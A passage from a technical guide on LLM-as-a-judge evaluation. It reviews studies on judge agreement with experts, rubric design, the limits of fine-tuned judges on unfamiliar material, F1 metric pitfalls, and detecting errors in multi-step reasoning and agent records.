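| Szymanski and colleagues | Which of two answers was better | Nothing specific to the request | GPT-4 | 60–68% | 72–75% |
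| Karp and colleagues | Points on broad criteria | Marking scheme and correct analysis | GPT-4o | Marks 51 to 77 points too high | Not reported |
| Namazov and colleagues | Whether passages supported a ruling and were sufficient | In some runs, four worked examples | Llama 3.1 70B | κ of 0.40 at best | Not reported |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Whether an answer met each criterion | Criteria for each question | GPT-4.1 | κ of 0.61 | κ of 0.59 |
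| Reese and colleagues | Yes or no to seven questions | The seven questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | κ of 0.75 | κ of 0.80 |
| Wang and colleagues | Up to 3 points per checkpoint | Checkpoints for each case | Three frontier models, averaged | Weighted κ of 0.94 | Not reported |

One difference is how much specialist knowledge the judge needed. A detailed criterion works like part of a reference answer. "No Free Labels" found that giving a judge a reference answer restored most of its agreement with human labels on questions it could not answer itself. In the telephone lease example from the previous section, a judge can apply the criterion "the accounting treatment is correct" only if it knows the accounting rule. If the criterion is "the answer gives the 2023 expense as $7,875", the judge only has to find that number in the answer.

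The studies also differ in how much weighing the judge had to do. To decide which of two answers is better overall, a judge may have to weigh, for example, an inaccuracy in one against a confusing layout in the other, and even experts may disagree about which matters more. When the judge assesses separate criteria instead, experts set the weights beforehand. *PRBench* gives each criterion between −10 and 10 points and uses a formula to add them up.

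Several of the studies also gave different judges the same material and found that some performed better than others. In the psychosis study, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.75 and Kimi K2 reached 0.56. On the law and finance questions, GPT-4.1 reached 0.605 and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.535. A more expensive judge is not always better. Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini because it matched GPT-4.1 and cost less to run.

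These differences tend to occur together, so it is hard to say how much each one matters. The studies with detailed criteria, for example, mostly used newer judges as well. A study from oil drilling is more informative because it varied the prompt and the size of the judge separately.

### Small judges with detailed criteria

*LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text* (Benzine, Sengupta and colleagues, from a workshop at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference) tested judges on daily drilling reports. A model turned sensor readings into a sentence describing the work, and the judge compared it with a reference sentence. In one example, the generated sentence looks like the reference but wrongly places the work between depths of 6,250 and 6,350 feet instead of 6,213 and 6,401 feet.

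*LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text* compared a simple request for a score with a detailed prompt that listed eight weighted criteria and drew on the work of expert annotators. Half the weight was on whether the sentence being judged named the right main operation. The detailed prompt helped more as the judges got larger. Only models with 70 billion parameters or more kept track of the field's requirements effectively, and smaller judges failed to track numbers and terminology even with the detailed prompt.

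The detailed prompt could even make small judges worse. Benzine and colleagues explain that a small model misapplies individual criteria, and the structure of the prompt then builds those errors into the score. A better rubric may therefore not make up for a small judge's lack of knowledge, because the judge still has to read the criterion, find the relevant detail in the output and notice a discrepancy such as that between 6,250 and 6,213.

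The researchers recommend having a program, rather than the judge, combine the scores for the eight criteria. A program could also compare the depths directly if the reports give them in a regular format.

The drilling study covers one narrow task, and its size threshold may not hold for newer models or ones trained for the task. Li and colleagues mention a version of Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned to check medical text, whose scores correlated with experts' at 0.83 on a set of clinical summaries. But the high figures in law, finance, psychosis and security are little evidence about small judges, because the smallest judge of known size in those studies has 32 billion parameters, more than twice the limit for a small judge.

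### Whether the published figures are too favourable

Most of the high agreement figures come from teams that needed their judge to work. Akyürek et al. and Wang et al. were each building a benchmark scored by a judge. Such a team can keep adjusting the prompt, criteria or model until the judge agrees with the experts, and may never publish the benchmark if the two still disagree.

Some of this adjustment is good practice for any user. Reese and colleagues, for example, used three practice cases to rewrite the criteria on which their raters disagreed, then left those cases out of the test. But they measured agreement after this careful preparation, so another team that writes its own criteria quickly should not expect to match it.

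Researchers can also raise a judge's agreement rate by choosing a lenient standard. Li and colleagues describe a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. If three experts split over a yes-or-no question, either verdict matches at least one of them, so the judge always meets the first standard. Readers should check which standard a reported rate uses.

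The review may be too optimistic for a similar reason. It compares κ from ten studies, percentage agreement from 13 and correlations from 13, so these comparisons cover at most 36 of its 134 studies. If teams with disappointing results were less likely to report them, the median κ of 0.78 is too high, but readers cannot tell from the review whether that happened.

Authors can also have a reason to report failure. Karp and colleagues present their result as support for the hypothesis that language models are not ready for legal work. They rely on three papers and one judge that was already more than a year old. Szymanski and colleagues also set out to examine the limits of judges, although they did report how often the experts disagreed.

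None of the studies settles how large these effects are. The most useful studies for choosing a judge report results for several judges, including weak ones, and show how closely the experts agree with each other.

### Putting expert knowledge into the rubric

If the judge lacks specialist knowledge, experts can write it into the criteria. The rules that Akyürek and colleagues gave their experts are a good starting point. Each criterion should cover one thing and contain all the information needed to apply it, and most readers should agree on whether an answer meets it. "Explains the tax consequences correctly" breaks all three rules. Some criteria should describe faults, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code.

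Another expert should check the criteria, because an error in one will affect every output the judge grades against it. For *PRBench*, a second specialist reviewed and edited each question's rubric. An independent expert then agreed with 93.9% of the criteria, leaving about one in sixteen in dispute.

Writing criteria for each question takes a lot of expert time. *PRBench* has 19,356 criteria for its 1,100 questions, or about 18 each. That work is practical for a fixed set of test questions that a company will use many times, such as to compare new versions of its model, but experts can't write criteria for questions that customers have yet to ask.

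For live outputs, the criteria have to be general, like the seven in the psychosis study. An expert can still put specialist knowledge into them. A bank's criteria might require any reply about early mortgage repayment to mention the repayment charge. But general criteria leave the judge more to interpret. It has to detect, for example, that a sympathetic sentence also confirms a delusion. The judge therefore needs a separate test with general criteria on real outputs, even if it did well with criteria written for each question.

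High agreement on the criteria also does not show that the criteria are complete. If a reply recommends a dangerous diet and no criterion covers it, the expert and the judge can agree on every criterion and still give the reply a good score. The dietitians and psychologists in the 2024 study had no fixed list, and they often objected to things a list might have left out.

Experts can help find gaps in a rubric by giving an overall verdict on some of the outputs before they see it. Suppose they reject 20 out of 100 outputs, and 8 of those 20 score well when the experts themselves apply the criteria. The rubric is then missing something, and a better judge would not help. If the 8 score well only when the judge applies the criteria, the rubric is sound and the judge is misapplying it.

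## Check how far the work lies from a fine-tuned judge's training data

A good rubric helps only if the judge applies it, and fine-tuning can make a judge worse at applying unfamiliar criteria. A fine-tuned judge learns to grade from examples with particular topics, formats and criteria. It often does well on tests that resemble those examples and much less well on material unlike them (out-of-distribution material). Anyone considering such a judge should find out what its training examples contained.

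### How a small judge is fine-tuned

Flow Judge dates from September 2024, but it remains a useful example because Flow AI described each step of its training.

1. A small team, helped by language models, wrote 31 criteria, such as whether a response is faithful to its source. Each had a rubric for each of three scoring scales.
2. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet adapted the rubrics to 14 fields, including law, healthcare and finance. Language models then rewrote them to add complexity and vary the wording, which brought the total to 2,604.
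3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented inputs and outputs for the judge to grade, aiming each output at a particular score.
4. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each graded the examples and explained their grades. Flow AI combined the two grades into one label and discarded examples with completely opposing grades.
5. Flow AI trained Phi-3.5-mini, a general model from Microsoft, on 3,594 of these examples so that it would produce similar explanations and scores.

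People reviewed samples at each stage, but the labels came from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Flow AI set aside 316 pass/fail examples as a test, and Flow Judge achieved an F1 score of 0.955 on them (1 is perfect). This score measures agreement with the two models, not with people. If both models overlook an accounting error, Flow Judge learns to overlook it too, and the test counts the shared mistake as a success. Flow AI also discarded the examples with opposing grades, which removed some of the hardest cases. The test used criteria that were new to the judge, but the fields, the author of the examples and the graders were the same as in training.

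In its model card for *Flow-Judge-v0.1*, Flow AI warns that the judge "may struggle with highly specialized domain knowledge or proprietary data" that its base model did not cover. Multi-step reasoning may also be a problem, so Flow AI advises running a meta-evaluation first. A task can therefore be too far from the base model's training, which supplies most of the judge's knowledge, or from the fine-tuning examples, which teach it how to grade.

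### Flow Judge's results on unfamiliar material

*RAGTruth* (2024) is a collection of model responses in which people marked invented or contradicted facts. In its data-to-text part, models wrote text from structured records about businesses. Flow Judge's F1 on this part was 0.341, compared with 0.525 for the untuned Phi-3.5-mini. F1 is misleading here, so the gap may not mean that fine-tuning made the judge worse.

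F1 combines recall and precision for whichever class the researchers treat as positive. Recall is the share of positive items that the judge identifies, and precision is the share of the items it labels positive that are actually positive.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The positive class in Flow AI's results must be the sound responses. The untuned model had a recall of 1.000 and a precision of 0.356, so it found every positive item, and those items made up at most 35.6% of the set. Hallucinated responses are too common to be that class, since 68.6% of the data-to-text responses in *RAGTruth* contain a hallucination. Recall in these results is therefore the specificity of hallucination detection. A judge that passed every output would get the same scores as the untuned model.

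The test set has 900 responses, according to *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses the same data. About 320 of them must be sound and 580 faulty. Flow Judge's recall of 0.249 means it passed about 80 sound responses, and its precision of 0.541 means it also passed about 68 faulty ones, so it caught about 512 faulty responses. The same calculation works for the other judges.

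| Judge | Reported F1 | Faults caught (sensitivity) | Sound responses passed (specificity) | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini, untuned | 0.525 | About 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.447 | 52% | 54% | 53% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.569 | 17% | 99% | 58% |
| Flow Judge | 0.341 | 88% | 25% | 57% |

Flow Judge distinguished sound responses from faulty ones about as well as GPT-4o-mini, but its F1 was far lower. GPT-4o-mini passed most responses, while Flow Judge flagged most of them. When sound responses are the positive class, F1 does not count correctly flagged faults, so it favours the more lenient judge.

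If faulty responses were the positive class, Flow Judge's F1 would rise to about 0.77 and the untuned model's would fall to about zero. But a judge that flagged every response as faulty would score 0.78. All four judges were close to useless on this task, which neither version of F1 shows.

The choice of positive class also affects comparisons with other systems. Flow AI concluded that its judge did much worse than Luna, a specialised hallucination detector with a published F1 of 0.759. But Luna's figure appears to count faulty responses as positive, in which case the two systems are about equal. The evidence comes from a neighbouring result, also copied from earlier work, which gives the tool TruLens a recall of 0.925 and a precision of 0.228 on the question-answering part of the data. Those figures would be impossible if sound answers were the positive class, because sound answers make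 up about 82% of that part.

Flow AI attributes the poor data-to-text result to a lack of JSON, a structured data format, in its training examples. That may partly explain the result, but the untuned model and the larger general models also did badly, and fine-tuning mostly replaced one kind of error with another.

It helped more on two sets of biomedical questions, raising accuracy from 68.1% to 80.7% on Covid-QA and from 69.6% to 76.7% on PubMedQA, although the judge also rejected 38% of the sound answers on PubMedQA. These results may slightly overstate the judge's accuracy, because Flow AI used benchmark scores to choose which version of the model to release.

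### Four kinds of distance

Flow Judge performed better on biomedical questions than on business records, so an unfamiliar topic is not the only risk. A job can differ from a judge's training examples in at least four ways.

| Kind of distance | Training examples | The job |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | General customer service | Marine insurance |
| Input format | Single replies in plain text | JSON records, or pairs of replies to compare |
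| Candidate model | Outputs of older, weaker models | Outputs of a newer model with subtler errors |
| Criterion | Overall helpfulness | Whether the reply mentions a repayment charge |

### Format and criterion

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four early fine-tuned judges on one another's test sets. Each had done about as well as GPT-4 on its own test, but most did much worse when the grading format changed.

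Prometheus, a fine-tuned judge, was trained to score single outputs. On its own test set, its scores had a correlation of 0.864 with the labels, compared with 0.742 for GPT-4. When choosing between two outputs in a set labelled by people, it was right only 29% of the time, compared with 76% for GPT-4. Having Prometheus score each output separately and comparing the scores raised its accuracy to 45%.

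The judges also had trouble with some specific criteria. Huang and colleagues asked two of them to check answers for factual errors, first with a prompt about factuality and then with each judge's original, general prompt. The judges were 58.3% and 47.9% accurate with the factuality prompt, and 59.6% and 48.9% accurate with the general one. They seemed to grade in their usual way with either prompt. However, a safety prompt did raise one judge's accuracy from 72% to 87%.

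Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning turned the judges into classifiers for a single task. To support this, they trained DeBERTa, a much smaller model that outputs only a label or score, on the same data. DeBERTa scored 81.3% on one judge's test set, compared with the judge's 82.4%. High accuracy on that test evidently did not require a general ability to follow instructions.

These judges were built on models from 2023. Broader training seems to reduce the problem. *Atla Selene Mini* reports that its judge, trained on single scores, pairwise choices and classifications, still outperformed its base model when the researchers changed the prompt's format. The training method may matter too. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), an image judge trained to imitate examples struggled with an unfamiliar pairwise format, while one trained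 by reinforcement learning, which rewards good verdicts, adapted to it.

But fine-tuned judges can still do poorly on custom criteria. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested five specialised models on tasks such as detecting text that could harm a brand. All five did worse on average than Qwen2.5 7B, a general model. Four were safety filters that weren't designed for custom criteria. The fifth, Prometheus 2, was designed for them, but it beat Qwen2.5 7B on only one of eight tasks. Biskupski and Kleber suggest that the pass/fail format or the lack of reference answers may have hurt its performance. Their 534 examples all had labels from a single person, so small differences between models mean little.

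Before collecting any labels, a user can check whether a judge responds to the criterion. For example, the user could ask the judge whether each of 50 customer-service replies is polite, and then whether each gives the correct refund period. If many of the replies are polite but give no refund period, and the two sets of verdicts are still almost identical, the judge is not responding to the criterion.

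### Topic

Fine-tuning can improve grading on topics that the training examples did not cover. *Atla Selene Mini* compared its judge with the untuned Llama 3.1 8B on expert-labelled data from two industries. Accuracy rose from 66% to 72% on financial questions and from 64% to 74% on medical conversations. But training a model to grade does not supply medical knowledge it lacks, and the fine-tuned judge was right only 62% of the time on whether a conversation contained enough information to reach the most likely diagnosis.

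The base model also matters. Laddha and colleagues found that the gap between small judges' accuracy on mathematics and on general tasks ranged from under 10% to nearly 40%, depending on the model family.

A fine-tuned judge's advantage can depend heavily on the test. Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, trained judges on 100,000 artificial examples. On an English test made in the same way, fine-tuning raised the average correlation of 8-billion-parameter judges with the labels from 0.60 to 0.84. On a different test with human labels, fine-tuning still helped these judges, but they did worse than untuned 70-billion-parameter models, and fine-tuning could even lower the larger models' scores.

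*JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges on several public benchmarks. ArmoRM, a specialised judge with 8 billion parameters, scored 88.4% on RewardBench and 55.8% on JudgeBench. JudgeBench is harder for all judges, so it is more informative to compare ArmoRM with a general model on each benchmark. ArmoRM was almost 10 points ahead of the untuned Qwen2.5 7B on RewardBench but about 2 points behind it on JudgeBench. Someone who saw only the RewardBench scores would have expected a clear benefit from ArmoRM. A specialised judge does not always lose its lead, since Qian and colleagues' own 14-billion-parameter judge led on both benchmarks.

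### Newer candidates, older candidates and unseen questions

A judge may also become less accurate when the candidate changes, even if the questions stay the same. Singh, Xu and colleagues tested this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025), using competition mathematics and multiple-choice questions from 14 fields.

The study divided the candidates into an older, weaker group, which solved 17% to 26% of the mathematics problems, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%. In each test pair, the judge had to choose between a correct and an incorrect response from the same candidate. Because the answers to the problems were known, the study did not depend on another model's opinion of which response was correct.

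Singh and colleagues trained three models as judges on responses from either the older or the newer candidates. The training methods were imitating correct verdicts written by GPT-4o, learning to prefer correct verdicts to incorrect ones, and a combination of the two. A judge scored a point only if it chose correctly with the responses in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The table shows the mathematics results for the combined method.

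| Judge | Responses used in training | New questions, older candidates | New questions, newer candidates | Training questions, fresh responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 30.8% | 27.8% | – |
| | Older | 58.5% | 55.3% | 63.4% |
| | Newer | 57.6% | 59.3% | 65.2% |
| Ministral 8B | None | 33.8% | 29.1% | – |
| | Older | 56.7% | 53.3% | 61.4% |
| | Newer | 58.8% | 60.9% | 67.3% |
| Mistral 24B | None | 40.8% | 38.0% | – |
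| | Older | 71.4% | 65.2% | 76.9% |
| | Newer | 68.5% | 71.1% | 81.3% |

In the last column, the responses come from the same group of candidates as in training.

The first test was whether judges trained on older candidates could grade newer ones. Accuracy was 0.9 to 6.2 points lower on the newer candidates in all nine combinations of judge and training method. Singh and colleagues take this as a failure to generalise, but the untrained judges also lost 2.7 to 4.7 points, so the newer candidates' responses may just be harder to grade. Changing the training data while keeping the test the same gives better evidence. In all nine combinations, judges trained on newer responses graded the newer candidates more accurately than judges trained on older responses, by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

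Judges trained on responses from newer candidates transferred more easily to older ones. On the older candidates' responses, they scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than judges trained on those responses.

The third test compared fresh responses to questions from the training set with responses to new questions. Accuracy was lower on the new questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, by as much as 10.2 points. The untrained judges did about equally well on both sets, so the new questions were not noticeably harder. The trained judges had evidently learned something about the particular questions they had seen.

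Changing candidates had smaller effects on the multiple-choice questions. Judges trained on older responses lost at most 1.8 points on newer candidates, and training on newer responses added 1.3 to 4.4 points.

Singh and colleagues also took judges trained on older responses and trained them further on newer ones, which they say made the judges more balanced. However, on new mathematics questions with newer candidates, accuracy rose only from 33.9% to 37.2% for Llama and from 65.4% to 66.1% for the 24-billion-parameter model, and it did not change for Ministral. Training on newer responses from the start had given 40.9% for Llama, 69.7% for the 24-billion-parameter model and 59.2% for Ministral.

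Training still helped, though less, when the judge assessed work further from its training data. Ministral, trained on older responses, scored 53.3% on new questions answered by newer models, compared with 29.1% without training. But the new questions came from the same collection as the training questions, and a company's own questions would usually differ much more. A user who switches to a newer candidate model should not assume that the judge's earlier test still applies.

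### Proprietary material

A company's internal material can be far from the judge's training data in all four ways at once. For example, an insurer's claim notes may cover unusual risks and follow the insurer's own template. The candidate may be a model the insurer fine-tuned itself, and the criteria may come from an internal policy.

No public benchmark can show whether a judge will work on such material. A benchmark measures the judge's error rate on its own examples, and only labelled examples of the insurer's notes can test whether the rate is the same on them. The judge or its base model may also have been trained on the benchmark, which could inflate the score. If the insurer published its notes as a benchmark, they would no longer be proprietary, and later models might train on them.

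A poor public score is not conclusive either. Flow Judge's result on business records is weak evidence of how it would grade short replies in plain text. Public benchmarks are still useful for choosing which judges to test first, especially if the benchmarks resemble the job in format and criterion.

Putting internal documents in the prompt can supply missing facts, but a small judge may not have room for them. Flow Judge accepts at most 8,192 tokens, roughly 6,000 English words, although its base model accepts 128,000. The instructions, rubric and output also count towards the 8,192 tokens, so a long policy manual would not fit.

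The company can test whether fine-tuning helps on its own material by running the judge and its untuned base model on the same labelled outputs. Suppose there are 100 faulty and 100 sound outputs. The base model catches 30 faults and passes 95 sound outputs, while the fine-tuned judge catches 80 faults and passes 50 sound outputs. Their overall accuracy is similar, at 62.5% and 65%, but the base model misses 70 faults and the fine-tuned judge raises 50 false alarms. If people review every flagged output, the company may prefer the fine-tuned judge. If the company rejects flagged outputs automatically, using that judge would mean losing half of its sound outputs.

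## Test the judge on multi-step reasoning and long agent records

A judge that knows an insurer's rules can still miss a mistake in the middle of a long piece of work. Suppose a repair bill lists $4,000 for parts and $1,200 for labour, and the customer's policy has a $500 excess, so the insurer owes $4,700. A candidate wrongly adds the two items to $5,400, then subtracts $700, the excess on another customer's policy, and arrives at the correct $4,700. Whether a judge should pass this answer depends on which of three jobs the user has given it.

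- **Matching** means comparing the final answer with a reference. The answer of $4,700 passes.
- **Detecting** means deciding whether the reasoning contains an error anywhere. This solution fails.
- **Locating** means finding the first error, which here is the addition.

People often confuse these jobs because a published score for any of them can appear as "accuracy on mathematics". Matching is enough when a trusted reference exists and only the final number matters. Without a reference, or if somebody will reuse the reasoning, the judge has to detect errors. Reusing the $700 excess, for example, would produce a wrong payout on the next claim. Locating the errors matters to whoever has to correct the work.

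### Matching a final answer to a reference

Small judges can match answers to a reference well on some material. Laddha and colleagues tested 16 general models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Two candidates answered the questions in eight datasets, producing 64,824 answers for each judge to grade. The judge received the question, the reference and the candidate's solution, with an instruction to consider only the final answer. A program determined the right verdict by extracting that answer and comparing it with the reference. The best judge, Phi-4, agreed with the program 89.55% of the time.

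That figure should be compared with the score of a judge that accepts every answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one candidate was right 95% of the time and the other 82%, so such a judge would score 89%. The table shows the same comparison for all eight datasets. A "quick" verdict is a single word, and a "reasoned" verdict is given after written reasoning.

| Dataset | Accept everything | Qwen2.5 7B, quick | Qwen2.5 7B, reasoned | Phi-4, quick | Phi-4, reasoned |
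|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 89.0% | 97.5% | 98.0% | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| GSM-Plus (altered school maths) | 69.7% | 97.2% | 94.5% | 97.0% | 90.3% |
| MATH (competition maths) | 63.4% | 93.1% | 90.9% | 92.1% | 91.9% |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 85.1% | 60.8% | 85.9% | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 80.7% | 60.0% | 84.9% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 61.4% | 55.4% | 75.7% | 79.5% | 79.2% |
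| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 73.0% | 64.4% | 85.4% | 93.9% | 92.7% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 60.2% | 56.4% | 80.3% | 86.0% | 85.5% |

Phi-4 scored 88.0% on ARC-Easy, only three points better than accepting everything. Qwen2.5 7B was excellent at mathematics, but its quick verdicts were worse than accepting everything on all five datasets outside mathematics.

Some of the judges' apparent errors may be the program's mistakes. On HellaSwag, nine results from six models lie between 79.2% and 79.7%. Laddha and colleagues attribute the low scores to the common sense that the questions require, but a judge with the reference only has to compare two option letters. Since several models score almost the same on such a simple task, the program has probably misread some of the candidates' answers. If so, the best judges are better at matching answers to the reference than the 89.55% figure suggests.

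For the three best judges with quick verdicts, 60% to 65% of errors were wrong answers accepted as right. Only about 30% of the answers were wrong, so Phi-4 must have accepted more than a fifth of the wrong answers while rejecting about 6% of the right ones, a leniency that its overall accuracy doesn't show.

Reasoning before the verdict made judges less accurate on mathematics in eight of the 13 that were tested both with and without it. Qwen2.5 3B fell from 96.0% to 85.5% on GSM-Plus when it reasoned first. Most of its extra errors were on solutions with partly sound reasoning and a wrong final answer. It followed the candidate's argument and accepted its conclusion, even though the reference contradicted it. On the general datasets, reasoning first improved accuracy for eight of the 13, and Qwen3-4B rose from 71.4% to 94.6% on WinoGrande.

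The wording of the prompt can matter as much. An instruction to be lenient and give partial credit lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B's quick verdicts from 86.8% to 76.6% but barely changed Qwen3-14B's.

Skill at matching is also weak evidence of skill at open-ended grading. Phi-4 ranked first of the 16 models at matching but ninth at scoring conversations, where its scores were compared with those of two much larger models.

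### How false alarms accumulate

To detect an error without a reference, a judge has to check the whole chain of reasoning. Suppose it checks every step and rejects the solution if it flags any of them. If it wrongly flags a share *f* of sound steps, and its mistakes on different steps are independent, then for a solution with *n* steps

share of sound solutions rejected = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

A judge that wrongly flags 2% of sound steps rejects 33% of sound 20-step solutions (1 − 0.98²⁰). If it wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, it rejects 64%.

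| Sound steps wrongly flagged | 5-step solutions rejected | 20-step solutions rejected | 50-step solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 2% | 10% | 33% | 64% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 92% |

To reject no more than 5% of sound 20-step solutions, the judge could wrongly flag only about one sound step in 390.

False alarms also make a judge look better at detecting errors than it is. If a judge catches 40% of faulty steps and wrongly flags 2% of sound ones, it will reject about 59% of 20-step solutions that contain one faulty step. In about a third of those rejections, it has missed the error and flagged only sound steps.

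False alarms also make it harder to locate errors. If the only error is at step 12, the judge has a 20% chance of flagging one of the 11 sound steps before it.

### Detecting errors without a reference

*HARD2VERIFY* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on this harder job. Three frontier models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) answered 80 recent problems from mathematics competitions, most of which asked for a proof. The researchers kept 200 solutions, containing 1,860 steps. Annotators, most of them with graduate degrees in mathematics or a related field, spent more than 500 hours labelling every step. A step counted as faulty if it was wrong, lacked sufficient justification or relied on an earlier faulty step. The annotators found 780 faulty steps, and only 42 of the 200 solutions had none.

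The judges read each solution without a reference and gave a verdict on every step. In the table, a solution counts as rejected if the judge flagged any step. The last column comes from a separate prompt to find the first error.

| Judge | Faulty steps caught | Sound steps passed | Faulty solutions rejected | Sound solutions passed | First error located |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B (small) | 13% | 84% | 30% | 81% | 9% |
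| Qwen3-8B (small) | 38% | 93% | 58% | 98% | 23% |
| Qwen3-14B (small) | 37% | 94% | 56% | 93% | 24% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 57% | 93% | 77% | 90% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 98% | 16% | 98% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 62% | 95% | 80% | 88% | 49% |
| GPT-5 (frontier in 2025) | 79% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 63% |

The small general models each caught fewer than 40% of the faulty steps. UniversalPRM 7B, a small model trained specifically to score steps, caught 48% but also flagged 20% of the sound ones.

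A larger judge isn't always better. Llama 3.3 70B accepted nearly every step, while Qwen3-8B caught far more faulty steps than models several times its size. One likely reason is that Qwen3-8B can reason at length before it answers, which Llama 3.3 70B does not do by default. More reasoning also raised gpt-oss-20B's score from 60 at its lowest reasoning setting to 71 at its highest, on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines success on faulty and sound steps. A majority vote over up to 16 low-effort attempts made almost no difference.

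This result is compatible with the matching test, where reasoning made the judge perform worse. A judge with a reference only has to compare two answers, and long reasoning can lead it away from the right verdict, whereas a judge without a reference has to work through the argument.

The errors that judges missed were often gaps in an argument. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved a claim for a single input and then treated it as true in general. The annotators rejected the step, but Seed-OSS-36B, an open model, passed it without mentioning the gap.

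The results also show that the assumption of independent mistakes fails. Qwen3-8B flagged 7.0% of sound steps, and the solutions averaged 9.3 steps. If its mistakes had been independent, it would have rejected about 49% of sound solutions of that length, but it rejected only one of the 42 sound solutions. On the same assumption, GPT-5 would have rejected about 42%, but it rejected six, or 14%.

Most of the false alarms must therefore have been in solutions that also contained real errors. The rule about dependent steps probably explains part of this. If the real error is at step 7 and a judge thinks it is at step 4, the judge will also flag steps 5 and 6 for relying on step 4. That produces three false alarms in a solution that deserved rejection anyway. The formula may be more accurate when the user submits each step in a separate call, because earlier verdicts then can't influence later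 ones. Either way, the reliable method is to count how many complete, sound solutions the judge rejects.

Pandit and colleagues also ask whether checking is easier than solving. Each of the three candidates graded its own solutions, and on most problems the share of steps it graded correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues take this as grounds for some optimism, but it shows only that the models usually did better than accepting every step, because a judge that did so would be right on exactly the share that had been written correctly.

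These scores date from October 2025. Frontier models have since become much stronger at mathematics, so GPT-5's results are weak evidence of how well the best current judges perform. The figures for small judges stay relevant for longer, because a downloaded copy of Qwen3-8B does not improve.

Older benchmarks are a poor measure of either group. ProcessBench, from 2024, also tests whether a judge can find the first error, but mostly in solutions by weaker models to questions with a single answer. Llama 3.3 70B scored 58.0 out of 100 on ProcessBench and 2.5 on the same task in *HARD2VERIFY*. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a specialised step-scoring model, scored 78.3 and 37.3 respectively.

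### Locating the error

GPT-5 rejected 94% of the faulty solutions but located the first error in only 63%. Qwen3-8B rejected 58% and located the first error in 23%. A rejection counts as a success even if the judge flagged the wrong step, so anyone using the judge to decide what to repair needs the rate for locating the first error.

Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C²-Faith*, studied the same gap using deliberately introduced errors. They took 450 mathematics solutions in which people had marked every step as correct. A model then rewrote one step near the middle of each so that it looked plausible but did not follow, for example by changing "add 19x" to "subtract 19x". In one test, the judge saw one step and everything before it, and decided whether the step followed. In another, it read the entire solution and named the first faulty step, if any. None of the three judges was a small open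 model.

| Judge | Single step: altered steps flagged | Single step: original steps flagged | Whole solution: altered solutions flagged | Whole solution: original solutions flagged | Whole solution: exact step named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% | 55.8% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% | 68.0% |

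The judges flagged about nine in ten altered solutions, but they also reported an error in 40% to 55% of the solutions that had none. DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most altered steps in the single-step test, partly because it flagged so many steps, altered or not.

False alarms probably also explain some of the location errors. All three judges tended to place the error too early, by 0.4 to 1.2 steps on average, which would happen if they sometimes flagged a sound step before reaching the altered one. When a judge reported an error in an altered solution, the step it named was within two steps of the altered one 76% to 81% of the time. That may be close enough for a person who will read the surrounding steps, but not for a program that automatically rewrites the named step.

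Inserted errors can be easier to catch than natural ones. Mittal and Arike changed one step and left the rest alone, so later steps could contradict the altered one. But Zhou and colleagues found that when strong candidates make a real mistake, they tend to build a consistent argument on it. High detection rates on inserted errors are therefore weak evidence that a judge will catch natural ones.

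The judges were worse at detecting missing steps. Mittal and Arike deleted up to 70% of the steps in the middle of each solution and asked the judges to rate its completeness from 0 to 4. With 70% deleted, the average ratings were between 2.9 and 3.3. GPT-4.1, when shown which steps were missing, gave an average of 2.2. This reference rating came from a model rather than people, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. A solution can read smoothly without the steps that justify it, so a user who cares about complete reasoning should include some solutions with missing steps in the test.

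### Agent records and research reports

An agent is a model that does a task by taking actions, such as searching the web, running commands or editing files. Its record lists its reasoning, its actions and their results, and can be far longer than a mathematical solution. A judge may have to check this record, the final product or both. Two 2026 studies tested judges on such material, and their results seem to conflict on how well judges perform.

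In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) took records and reports from research agents, which search for information and write up what they find. They altered one place in each to introduce a particular fault, such as a claim the evidence did not support. Two annotators checked that the altered version contained the fault and the original did not. The judges then scored the two versions separately. A judge succeeded only if it gave the original a higher score.

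| Judge | Faults in reasoning | Faults in tool use | Faults in reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (small) | 0.7% | 3.8% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 1.5% | 39.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (frontier) | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
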